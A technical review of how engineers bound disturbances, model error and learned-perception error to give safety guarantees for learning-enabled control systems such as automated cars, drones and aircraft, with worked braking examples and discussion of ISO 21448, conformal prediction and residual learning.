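Traditional safety standards deal mainly with faults. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, but a learned component can cause an accident even when nothing has failed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module that misidentifies objects under certain conditions while all the hardware works. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases and foreseeable misuse. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the hazards ISO 21448 addresses as coming from "correct but inadequate function".

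The standard's central concept is the triggering condition, which *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) paraphrases as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In an example from *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), an automated car passes parked vehicles that hide a pedestrian. The car's insufficiency is that it cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, and the pedestrian's presence in the hidden area is the triggering condition. One remedy is to require that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

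The braking vehicle also has a triggering condition, a 12% downhill slope. Gravity reduces the vehicle's deceleration there by nearly 1.2 m/s², so if it begins full braking 50 metres from the obstacle, it reaches the obstacle at about 4 m/s even though its brakes, sensors and software all work as designed.

According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers working to ISO 21448 search systematically for insufficiencies and their triggering conditions, then improve the system or restrict its function where the risk is too high. Restricting the function often means narrowing the operating limits, such as by keeping the vehicle off steep roads. Developers must also show that the remaining risk, including the risk from unidentified scenarios, meets stated acceptance criteria, and they must continue monitoring once the system is in service.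 Safety here means tolerable risk, which is a looser requirement than invariance.

ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document for AI, covers systems that meet their safety requirements in only part of the input space. The developer then has to identify that part, and a single overall limit can describe it poorly. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a learned driving planner under sensor noise and found that a single noise limit was too strict for four of six driving scenarios. It proposes setting the limit for each scenario and adding a budget for severe failures, because two kinds of noise that produce the same average error can cause serious errors at different rates.

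### Bounding the disturbance

*Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists what can disturb a connected car: sensor noise, uncertain perception and planning, imprecise actuators, software that runs late, and faulty communication with other vehicles. A proof needs some description of these disturbances. Schoellig and colleagues distinguish two kinds, a bounded set and a probability distribution, either of which can come from prior knowledge or from data.

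With a bounded set, the designer assumes a hard limit on disturbances and gets a guarantee that holds for any sequence of them within that limit. If the vehicle's designer assumes a limit of 1 m/s² and the actual disturbance is 2 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds, and braking from 50 metres ends in a collision at 10 m/s.

The natural response is to choose a generous limit, and this fails in a different way. Suppose the actuator in the one-variable loop can push by at most 0.3 per step. From a positive state $x$ the strongest correction leaves $1.2x - 0.3$, and a disturbance of up to $\bar w$ may be added to that. The state stops growing only if the sum is no larger than $x$, so

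$$x \le 5\,(0.3 - \bar w)$$

The controller can hold any deviation up to 1 when $\bar w = 0.1$, but only up to 0.5 when $\bar w = 0.2$. Once $\bar w$ exceeds 0.25, it cannot guarantee that it will hold the state even from a start at zero, because a single disturbance can carry the state past the largest deviation from which the controller could recover. Similarly, the vehicle needs a 200-metre gap if the designer assumes an adverse acceleration of 4 m/s², and no gap is long enough at 5 m/s².

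With a probability distribution, the designer does not have to name a hard limit, but the guarantee becomes a chance constraint, meaning that the system meets its limits with at least some stated probability. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a simulated car that must stay below a speed limit on terrain it has learned from data. The controller keeps the car's predicted speed below the limit by $\beta$ standard deviations. The car exceeded the limit with $\beta = 0$. Raising $\beta$ to 2 eliminated the observed violations but made the car perform its task less well. Additional data from the unexplored stretch of terrain recovered some of that performance.

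Such guarantees are sensitive to the assumption made about how disturbances at different moments are related. Consider a vehicle whose adverse acceleration averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and which needs a gap long enough for about 98% of stops. If the acceleration changes independently every tenth of a second, its effects mostly cancel and a gap of 41.5 metres is enough. If the acceleration comes from a slope that stays the same throughout the stop, the gap must be 50 metres. Measurements pooled from many roads could give the same histogram in both cases. Standard results in stochastic stability assume that disturbances are independent over time, which suits electronic noise much better than hills or a steady crosswind.

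### Bounds learned from data

The most popular tool for learning a bound is the Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a predicted value and a standard deviation for every input. Control engineers use it to estimate the part of the dynamics their model leaves out, and take the disturbance set to be the prediction plus or minus a few standard deviations. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give, the variance at a new input $z$ is

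$$\sigma^2(z) = \kappa(z,z) - K_z^\top (K + \Sigma^w)^{-1} K_z$$

The designer chooses the kernel function $\kappa$, which specifies how closely related the values at two inputs should be. $K_z$ compares the new input with the recorded ones, $K$ compares the recorded ones with each other, and $\Sigma^w$ describes the measurement noise. The subtracted term is large near the data, which makes the band narrow. It vanishes far from the data, so the band returns to its full width there, as a safety engineer would want.

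Once the kernel is fixed, the width of the band depends only on where the measurements lie, not on their values, so a surprising result does not widen it. Engineers usually tune the kernel to the data, which helps where data are available. In the terrain example, a model with the right periodic form correctly predicted the ground across a stretch without measurements, but wrong assumptions could produce confident, wrong predictions.

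Researchers have known about this weakness for years. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) called the validity of such guarantees unclear, because model misspecification should be expected in any realistic setting. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche's *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) objected that existing bounds rely on prior knowledge that is unavailable in many real tasks, and derived a bound from a limit on how steeply the unknown function can change. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) ran one safe-control algorithm with several error bounds and found that its success rate depended on which bound it used.

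In the clearest hardware demonstration, from *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues flew small quadrotors between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 metres up. A learning controller flew the vehicle, and a safety controller took over at the edge of a computed safe set. The disturbance was an unexplained vertical acceleration, which they first assumed to lie within ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. After ten seconds of flight, they replaced this assumption with a 95% band from a Gaussian process. The new safe set was too permissive because the band was based on too little data. The vehicle soon measured disturbances near the edge of the band, and a monitor kept it away from the ground. With twenty seconds of data, the estimate improved and normal flight resumed.

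In another test the team set the bound by hand at ±2 m/s², which more than covered the model's known errors, and then switched on a fan that pushed the quadrotor sideways. Its stabilising controllers worked harder to compensate, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. Without the monitor, the vehicle struck the ground repeatedly, even though the safety controller was running and its proof was sound, because the bound had not accounted for the fan's effect. With the monitor, it stayed out of the affected air.

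Newer work extends the approach to plants too complex for a hand-written model. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), the controller plans with a world model, a network trained to predict what happens next, against an adversary that can distort the predictions up to a limit. The method calibrates this limit from data instead of prescribing it as earlier methods of this kind did, so the limit may not hold in conditions the data do not contain.

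### A wrong plant parameter

Some errors, such as a miscalculation of the aircraft's weight, do not resemble a gust. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter prototype built for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traced the accident to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Flights resumed on 21 May after a software change and a joint review with the Air Force.

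The autopilot was new. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports that it uses non-linear inversion, in which the controller uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the commands that should produce a desired motion. No source describes the autopilot as learned, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that it is separate from the "AI pilot" software that directs the aircraft's manoeuvres. A learned component above the autopilot in the control hierarchy would still have depended on it.

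Weight and centre of gravity are parameters of the plant model. The company's statement does not give the size of the error, but the braking vehicle shows how such an error can matter. If a load raises the vehicle's mass by 25% and the braking force stays the same, the vehicle decelerates at 4 m/s² instead of 5. The gap it needs is again 50 metres, this time on a level road in still air. A bound on wind would not have covered this case, so the designer also has to state a range for the mass, and something has to check that the real mass lies within it.

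The company's president told Trimble that its standard autopilot had logged 9.3 million flight hours and the new one about 43 flights. Those hours came from long-endurance aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard, so they were evidence for different operating limits.

### Finding the edge conditions

The obvious places to look for failures are the corners of the operating range, where several factors take their worst permitted values together. The vehicle needs 50 metres to stop with either the slope or the load alone. With both, its deceleration falls to 3 m/s² and it needs 67 metres. A designer who tested each factor separately would have approved a gap of 50 metres, which is too short when both apply.

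Ten factors give 1,024 corners, and twenty give over a million. The worst case is guaranteed to be at a corner only when each factor makes things steadily worse, as mass and slope do here. A perception network, for example, may work in full sun and in darkness but fail at one angle of evening light, in the middle of the range.

Incident records and operating logs can reveal conditions that nobody would have thought to list, as the YFQ-42A crash did. To use such records systematically, developers need to know which conditions their logs already cover. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with the parameters of the operating range to generate families of test scenarios. It also proposes labelling fleet logs by the same scheme, but leaves that for future work. However, logs cover only what has already happened, and a new aircraft has hardly any logs.

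Simulation lets engineers look for failures before they happen. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework that generates layouts with clutter, narrow passages and blocked views, and runs navigation software through them. When the software breaks a safety limit, the framework flags the layout as what ISO 21448 calls an unknown unsafe scenario. Developers can then treat it as a known unsafe scenario.

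Senczyszyn and colleagues instead propose stepping through a grid of eight disturbances: sensor noise, blockage and delay; actuator lag and noise; and wind, fog and moving obstacles in the environment. Testing five levels of each would mean 390,625 combinations, or nearly eight million flights at twenty per combination. Their published test varied only the wind and the arrangement of trees. They acknowledge that even a systematic search can miss rare edge cases, and any search in simulation will miss those the simulator does not reproduce.

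Researchers still lack a bound on disturbances and model error that holds in conditions the data do not cover and is small enough to leave the controller a feasible action. Data alone cannot provide this bound, because an unknown function can take any value between two measurements. Every existing bound adds an assumption, such as a kernel or a maximum steepness, and engineers have no general way to check that assumption on a real plant before it is violated.

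## Measuring perception error and allowing for it in the controller

The braking vehicle needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s when an adverse acceleration of up to 1 m/s² pushes it forward. That is a true distance, and the controller only has a measured one. Suppose a camera network estimates the gap with an error of at most 2 metres. When it returns 50 metres, the obstacle may be only 48 metres away, and a vehicle that starts braking there can hit it at 4 m/s. To be sure of 50 metres, the vehicle has to start braking while the measured gap is still at least

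$$50 + 2 = 52 \text{ metres}$$

If the speed measurement is exact, the condition for the measured gap $\hat d$ at any speed is $\hat d \ge v^2/8 + 2$.

The calculation is easy given the 2 metres, but a trained network does not come with such a figure. Much research on learning-based control avoids this problem. The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues concentrates on state feedback, where the controller receives the true state, and discusses measured outputs only in places.

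### Turning a camera into a sensor with a stated error

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, treat the camera and network together as a "virtual sensor". The camera produces an image $z = q(x)$, where $q$ is the unknown and very complicated function that determines what the scene looks like from state $x$. The network $p$ turns the image into a few numbers:

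$$y_k = p(z_k) = C x_k + e_k$$

The known matrix $C$ selects the part of the state that the network estimates, such as position but not velocity. The term $e_k$ is the network's error. The controller can then use $y_k$ like any imperfect sensor reading, except that the error depends on where the vehicle is and tends to grow away from the training data.

The central assumption limits how fast it grows. Let $e(x)$ be the error at state $x$ and $x_d$ a state in the training data. Within a distance $r$ of $x_d$,

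$$\|e(x) - e(x_d)\| \le S\,\|x - x_d\|$$

If the error on the training data is at most $R_0$, the error at a state $x$ near a training state $x_d$ is at most $R_0 + S\|x - x_d\|$. To estimate $S$, Dean and colleagues collect a second set of images around each training state and take the steepest change they observe, plus a margin that shrinks as the samples become denser. The margin depends on another smoothness constant, which the designer must assume.

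This bound is useful only if the vehicle stays near its training data, and whether it stays there depends on the error. For a linear plant with known dynamics, Dean and colleagues solve both problems together. Let $D$ be the furthest the plant would stray from the training states if its measurements were perfect. Let $\Phi$ be the controller's sensitivity, the largest deviation that measurement errors of size 1 can cause. Then

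$$\|x - x_d\| \le D + \Phi\|e\| \quad\text{and}\quad \|e\| \le R_0 + S\|x - x_d\|$$

where the norms are the largest values over the whole run. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$\|e\| \le \frac{R_0 + S D}{1 - S\Phi}$$

provided that $S\Phi < 1$ and the resulting deviation stays within $r$. (The theorem as printed leaves out the $S$ in front of $D$, but the steps of its proof lead to this version.)

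In the one-variable loop with the factor −0.7, a measurement error enters as $-0.7e_k$ and its effect halves at each later step, so $\Phi = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4$. Suppose the only training state is zero, which makes $D = 0.2$, and let $R_0 = 0.02$ and $S = 0.3$. The error is then at most $0.08/0.58$, or about 0.14, and the state stays within 0.39, so the slope limit must hold out to at least 0.39. If training data covered the whole interval from −0.2 to 0.2, $D$ would be almost zero and the error bound would fall to about 0.034. More data near the target does not help if $S$ exceeds $1/1.4$, or about 0.71, the value at which a persistent underestimate made this loop unstable.

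Dean and colleagues describe a class of systems for which this small-gain condition is necessary. If the controller's sensitivity reaches $1/S$, some error function with slope $S$ destabilises the loop. The condition is therefore not excessively cautious for these systems, although small-gain arguments, which multiply worst cases together, have that reputation. Designers can reduce the sensitivity, but the vehicle then follows its route less closely.

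The experiment used 800 × 600 dashboard images from the CARLA driving simulator. It modelled the vehicle as a point that the controller accelerates in two directions, and the vehicle had to follow a fixed closed route. One version estimated position with a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. Another matched each image against a map built from about 200 reference images. In both, the error grew with distance from the training data roughly as assumed. Over 200 runs, controllers designed with the sensitivity condition stayed near the training data. Standard optimal controllers without it drove the vehicle away from the data until perception and control both failed.

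The experiment supports the mechanism, but it covers only one route in one simulated scene. The theorem also assumes that the state alone determines the image, so it doesn't cover rain or a newly parked lorry unless someone can bound the effect on the network's output.

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to nonlinear plants. It reduces each image to a few numbers with a large pretrained vision network and a small trained projection, then fits a polynomial $b(x)$ that lies above the recorded errors and varies with the state. The planner optimises the route and the feedback together, so it can route through places where $b(x)$ is small. In 750 runs of a simulated car, the method broke a constraint in 1.6%, compared with 6.5% for a controller that planned its route as if observations were perfect. A simulated quadrotor had no violations.

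Under the theorem's assumptions, the car should have had none either. The fitting procedure allows some recorded errors above $b(x)$ to get a smoother curve, so the curve is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit. Leeman and colleagues say it is most reliable near its calibration data. They advise refitting it for each new environment, which they found takes few samples.

### How the error enters a safety condition

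The vehicle's 2 metres came straight off the measured gap because the gap appears directly in its safety margin. In most systems the error also affects the predicted effect of an action. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, work this out for control barrier functions. A control barrier function $h$ is non-negative on the safe set, and its condition limits how fast the state may approach the edge. With an estimated state $\hat x$ in place of the true one, the condition on the action $u$ becomes

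$$\dot h(\hat x, u) - \epsilon(y)\,(a + b\|u\|) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the predicted rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that sets the permitted rate of approach. The term $\epsilon(y)$ bounds the estimation error for measurement $y$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ bound how steeply the other terms vary with the state. When $\epsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary condition. The extra term grows with the size of the action because the same error in the estimated state can cause a larger error in the predicted effect of a stronger action.

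If $\epsilon$ is too large, no action satisfies the condition. The same formulas therefore give the largest tolerable error at each state. A developer can use this error as an accuracy target and collect more training images for states where it is small.

The test used a simulated Segway balancing on two wheels. With a constant error of 0.2 in the tilt angle, a filter using the ordinary condition let the machine leave its safe set, while the modified filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images supplied the tilt and position. In that run the machine stayed safe even though the estimation error peaked at 0.201, slightly exceeding the filter's chosen bound of 0.2.

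### Tying the permitted error to the state

Using a single error figure for all distances can make the vehicle keep a larger gap than necessary. If its network is accurate to within 4% of the gap, the error at 50 metres is up to 2 metres, and the measured gap must still be 52 metres. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs a gap of only 12.5 metres. Allowing for a 4% error raises that to 13 metres, while a fixed allowance of 2 metres would raise it to 14.5.

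Perception contracts build this dependence into the specification. As Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it, a contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted perceived values, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state and every environment in a stated range, the perception system's output lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its safety requirement whenever perception returns any values in $M(x)$.

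Enlarging $M(x)$ makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder, and correctness becomes impossible if $M(x)$ is very large. If both conditions hold for all the states the system can reach, the real system is safe. The contract also gives developers a specification to test the network against, which they otherwise lack.

Li and colleagues take $M(x)$ to be a ball. They fit its centre by regression, which corrects for any consistent bias, and choose its radius so that a set fraction of the samples falls inside. The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed fraction can be from the true one:

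$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted gap between the two fractions and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 0.1\%$, this comes to about 34,500 samples.

The method was applied to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of rectangles that shrink towards the touchdown point. The algorithm computes every state the aircraft could reach if perception satisfied the contract. If any of these states fall outside the rectangles, it divides the set of starting positions, discards the lighting conditions that cause the worst errors, fits a new contract and repeats the computation.

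After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of lighting conditions for which the calculation succeeded. All 30 test landings in those conditions were safe, while eight of ten landings in the discarded conditions were unsafe. The discarded conditions included nearly normal daylight with the sun at certain angles, which washed out the runway. In much dimmer light, the same sun angles helped the network.

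The proof requires every perceived value to lie in the contract, but the target was 90%. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of perceived values did, which still leaves about 14 violations among the roughly 1,000 observations in each landing. One landing left the computed set of reachable states but stayed within the safe rectangles. In a second study, of a drone flying through gates, the target was only 70%. Hoeffding's inequality also applies only to a contract chosen before anyone looks at the samples, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it counts, so the fresh landings are better evidence than the formula.

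A controller in operation has to work in the opposite direction, from the perceived value to the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trains a map from each perceived value to a set of possible errors, which the controller can allow for. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) instead inverts an existing contract to find the states that could have produced the observation.

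### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Engineers keep the data that set the bound separate from the data that trained the network. For the braking vehicle the procedure would be:

1. Train the network, then leave it unchanged.
2. Record 99 new stops, using a surveying laser to measure the true gap.
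3. For each stop, note the largest error in the network's measured gap.
4. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
5. Choose the acceptable chance $\alpha$ that the bound fails, and take the error in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of errors and the brackets mean rounding up.
6. In operation, assume that the true gap lies within this bound of the measured one.

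With 99 errors and a target of 95%, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 2 metres, the vehicle starts braking when the measured distance is 52 metres.

If nothing distinguishes the next stop from the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in a sorted list of all the errors. It exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error only if it takes one of the last five positions, which has a probability of 5%.

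The condition that nothing distinguishes the new stop is called exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the 100 stops would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent stops drawn from the same mixture of roads, weather and speeds satisfy it. Step 3 takes one number per stop because successive images from the same stop are nearly identical and so generally not exchangeable. That number is the largest error, so the guarantee covers the whole stop instead of a single image.

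The guarantee is an average over all conditions, so the 95% figure can be correct even if 4% of stops happen at night and the network fails on every one of them. High confidence also requires many recorded stops. Because the position $k$ cannot exceed $n$, a 95% bound needs at least 19, and a failure rate of one in a billion would need about a billion.

### Why feedback breaks the guarantee

Engineers recorded the 99 stops on a vehicle with an existing braking rule. When they build the bound into that rule, the vehicle brakes earlier. The camera then views obstacles from different distances and at different speeds, where the network's errors may differ. Engineers could record another 99 stops and compute a new bound, but using that bound would change the rule again.

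Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which this circularity makes a controller unsafe. They bound the error of a learned dynamics model rather than a camera, but note that earlier conformal methods for perception also need exchangeable data. In the example, the state must stay at or above zero, and the model has the direction of the action's effect wrong. During calibration a constant action happens to push the state upwards, so every run is safe. A controller built with the resulting conformal margin relies on the model, so near zero it pushes the state down and out of the safe set. The margin was correct for the calibration runs, but the new controller doesn't produce runs like them.

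Their remedy follows a method they published a year earlier. In Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, the uncertain quantity is the path of a pedestrian who reacts to a car. The car starts with a generous safety radius, say 2 metres around the predicted path, and drives with it while recording what pedestrians do. A conformal calculation gives a tighter radius for that way of driving. Before the car changes its driving, the method adds an allowance for how much the change could alter the pedestrians' movements:

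$$\text{largest change in path} \le \beta_T \times \text{largest change in the car's actions}$$

The car then drives with the new radius, and the cycle repeats. Each round keeps its own safety guarantee, which also accounts for the chance that the calibration data are unrepresentative. For 99% confidence in 95% coverage, the formula therefore requires more than 920 runs per round instead of 99.

The constant $\beta_T$ depends on limits on how strongly pedestrians respond to the car. Nobody can observe these limits directly, and the method would need a similar limit for a camera network, on how fast its errors change from view to view. The method also assumes that the first radius is valid. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) computes a separate bound for each region of the state space and widens it according to the region's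 size, which also requires assuming a limit on how steeply the error can vary. All of these methods replace the exchangeability assumption with a limit on slope like the one Dean, Matni and colleagues assumed in 2019.

Other methods avoid a slope limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) separates methods that anticipate a shift from those that react to it. To anticipate a shift, engineers give more weight to the recorded cases that the new policy is more likely to meet. The weights are ratios of probabilities, which are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data such as images. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that updating a policy in every round makes the data depend on their own history, which the usual ratios do not explicitly account for. Reactive methods widen the bound after it fails and narrow it after successes, so that the failure rate meets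 its target over time. For a vehicle, the bound may widen only after a collision.

### Missed objects and false detections

The methods so far handle cases where the network finds an obstacle but misjudges its position. Widening the error radius does not fix missed or false detections. If the network misses an obstacle altogether, the controller has no measured gap from which to subtract 2 metres. False detections are also dangerous, because a vehicle that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

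Conformal prediction can hide missed objects. Suppose the network misses the obstacle in three of the 99 stops, and the engineers record those errors as infinite. The three errors are the last in the sorted list, so the 95th smallest error may still be 2 metres. The 95% statement remains true, but the vehicle hits the obstacle in 3% of stops. Developers therefore have to report the rate of missed objects separately from the size of the position error.

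One way to reduce missed obstacles is to add a second kind of sensor, such as radar. If the camera and the radar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, they both miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. If half of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also make the radar miss, the rate is about one in 200. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the sensors fail for different reasons, so engineers have to measure how often one sensor fails when the other has failed. They must also decide what to do when the sensors disagree. Braking when either sensor detects something causes fewer misses but more false alarms than waiting for both.

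The other answer is tracking, in which software links detections over successive images and predicts where each object should appear next. If an obstacle disappears from one image, the tracker keeps it in the estimate with growing uncertainty. It can also ignore a shadow that appears in only one image. But waiting for two more images to confirm a detection takes 0.2 seconds at ten images a second, and a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 4 metres in that time. Tracking suits brief errors but does not help when the network never detects an obstacle, such as an overturned lorry unlike anything in its training data. A second, different sensor is better for such persistent errors because it may detect the lorry.

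The control theory for such failures is less developed than the theory for bounded errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models the system as jumping at random between modes, with a control gain for each, and derives a condition under which the average squared deviation stays bounded. A missed detection could be one of these modes. However, the jump rates have to be estimated, and a bound on the average still allows rare collisions. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends monitors that check learned perception during operation.

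Camera-based control lacks an error bound that includes missed objects and remains valid after a controller designed using the bound changes what the camera views.

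## Choosing and training a learned controller with a stability proof

After bounding the disturbance and the measurement error, engineers must decide how much of the controller to learn. A controller that keeps more known physics needs less data and is easier to prove stable, but engineers can use it only where they already understand most of the plant. The table lists the options in order, starting with those that keep the most known structure.

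| What the data supply | Knowledge needed | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forces missing from a physical model | Most of the plant's dynamics, and a limit on the learned part's error | Minutes of flight, in the drone examples below | The deviation stays within a bound set by that error |
| A model for planning, with its uncertainty | The form of the model and a description of the disturbance | Recorded states and actions across the operating range | Constraints hold, either always or with a stated probability |
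| A policy, trained with a Lyapunov function | A complete model of the plant | States sampled from that model | Convergence from every state in a certified region of the model |
| A policy, trained by reinforcement learning | A reward, and a simulator or the plant itself | Very large numbers of trials | None of its own |

### Learning only the unmodelled forces

When a drone flies close to the ground, its downwash creates extra lift that simple flight models leave out. In *Neural Lander* (2019), Guanya Shi, Xichen Shi and colleagues kept a conventional model-based controller and trained a network to predict this missing force, which the controller then cancels. Engineers call this residual learning because the network learns what the known physics doesn't account for.

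The one-variable loop shows what the proof requires. Add an unknown force $d(x)$ to the plant and let the controller subtract a learned estimate $\hat d(x)$:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + d(x_k) + u_k + w_k, \qquad u_k = -0.7\,x_k - \hat d(x_k)$$

If the error of the estimate grows no faster than $L$ times the state, so that $|d(x) - \hat d(x)| \le L|x|$, then

$$|x_{k+1}| \le (0.5 + L)\,|x_k| + 0.1$$

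The loop is stable for any $L$ below 0.5, and the state ends within $0.1/(0.5 - L)$ of zero. This bound is 0.2 for a perfect estimate ($L = 0$), 0.25 for $L = 0.1$ and 1 for $L = 0.4$. At $L = 0.5$, the error can fully cancel the loop's tendency to return to zero, and a steady disturbance then moves the state further away at every step.

A stronger correction, $-1.2x$ instead of $-0.7x$, would tolerate a worse network, keeping the loop stable for any $L$ below 1. But if the measurement arrives one step late, the stronger correction makes the loop unstable, while the weaker one still works.

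The Neural-Lander team used spectral normalisation to limit a network's slope. As Schoellig and colleagues describe it, training rescales each layer's weight matrix so that it cannot stretch any input by more than a chosen factor. With common activation functions, the network's slope is then at most the product of these factors, so four layers limited to 0.8 each give a slope of at most 0.41.

Neural-Lander needs this limit partly because the aerodynamic force depends on the rotor speeds, while the controller uses the predicted force to choose those speeds. It handles this circular dependence by repeated substitution, which converges only if the prediction changes slowly enough with the command. The stability proof also uses the limit. It shows that if the prediction error has a known bound, the drone's tracking error shrinks exponentially to a level proportional to that bound. In landing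 tests, the baseline controller left the drone about 13 centimetres too high, and the learned correction removed this error.

A slope limit alone does not make the estimate accurate. Suppose the true force and the network each have a slope of up to 0.4. Their difference could then have a slope of 0.8, which is too steep for the proof, even though the loop would have been provably stable without the network. The designer therefore also needs evidence that the network is accurate in the states the plant will visit, and faces the same difficulty as with any disturbance bound learned from data.

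Using one slope limit for the whole operating range is also needlessly conservative. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) considers plants with known nonlinear terms but unknown coefficients. Its method uses the actual curvature of each term instead of treating all of them as a worst-case disturbance. In simulation, it tolerated nonlinearities up to 188 times larger than a slope-based method could, and certified invariant sets up to 4.1 times larger. However, engineers have to list the right nonlinear terms in advance, and they often choose a neural network to avoid doing that.

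Neural-Lander's network is fixed after training, so it cannot follow a changing wind. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the unknown force into two factors:

$$f(x, \text{wind}) \approx \phi(x)\,a(\text{wind})$$

The network $\phi$ captures what different winds have in common and stays fixed in flight. The controller updates only the short list of coefficients $a$, using the drone's tracking error and the force that has just acted on it. The team trained the network on 12 minutes of flight in winds of up to 6.1 m/s, then flew figures of eight in a wind tunnel at up to 12.1 m/s. Caltech reported that average errors were 2.5 to 4 times smaller than with comparable adaptive controllers that had no deep network.

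The proof again shows that the error converges exponentially to within a bound, which depends on how well the fixed network can represent the force and how quickly the wind changes. The tests at twice the training wind speed are good evidence that the representation extrapolates, but they don't establish the error bound that the proof requires at that speed.

### Planning with a learned model and its uncertainty

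Unlike residual learning, which corrects for the present moment, model predictive control plans a sequence of future actions at each step, applies the first, and plans again from the new measurement. It can therefore enforce limits on the state and the actuators directly. The robust version also leaves a margin for every effect the disturbance and the model's error could have.

Suppose the one-variable loop must keep $|x|$ below 1. If the controller follows a fixed list of actions, disturbances of up to 0.1 can carry the state more than 1 away from the plan by the seventh step, so no seven-step plan can guarantee the limit. If the controller instead adds a correction of −0.7 times any deviation from the plan, the deviation stays within 0.2. The controller can then plan any number of steps ahead, provided that the planned state stays within ±0.8 and the plan leaves the actuator room for corrections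 of up to 0.14.

A learned model makes the margin larger. Suppose the growth factor is estimated from data as 1.2 ± 0.05. For states up to 1, the model error can add 0.05 to the disturbance at each step, which raises the margin to 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and leaves 0.7 for the plan. If the estimate is only 1.2 ± 0.4, the margin is 1 and leaves nothing for the plan. The loop itself would still be stable, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. The margin is too large for planning because the planner assumes the largest model error at every state, including states near zero, where the error is small.

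Schoellig and colleagues describe the same calculation for linear models with many states, and versions that use the uncertainty band of a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process versions involve more approximation. A Gaussian process predicts one step ahead, so the controller has to estimate how uncertainty builds up over a whole plan. Some methods simplify this by ignoring correlations between successive errors. Fitting time also grows with the cube of the number of samples, so twice the data takes about eight times as long.

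The plan must also guarantee safety after its last step, usually by ending in an invariant set. According to Schoellig and colleagues, such sets are often hard to construct for these learned models, so engineers fall back on sampling, backup controllers or soft constraints. A soft constraint penalizes temporary violations instead of forbidding them, so a plan always exists but safety is no longer strictly guaranteed.

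Engineers can also build stability into the learned model. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes models that map the measurements to new coordinates in which the dynamics are linear, then restrict the linear part so that its predictions cannot grow. This suits a building's heating or any other plant that settles by itself. It would be a mistake for the one-variable loop, because the model could not represent growth of 20% a step, and a controller designed on it might apply no correction.

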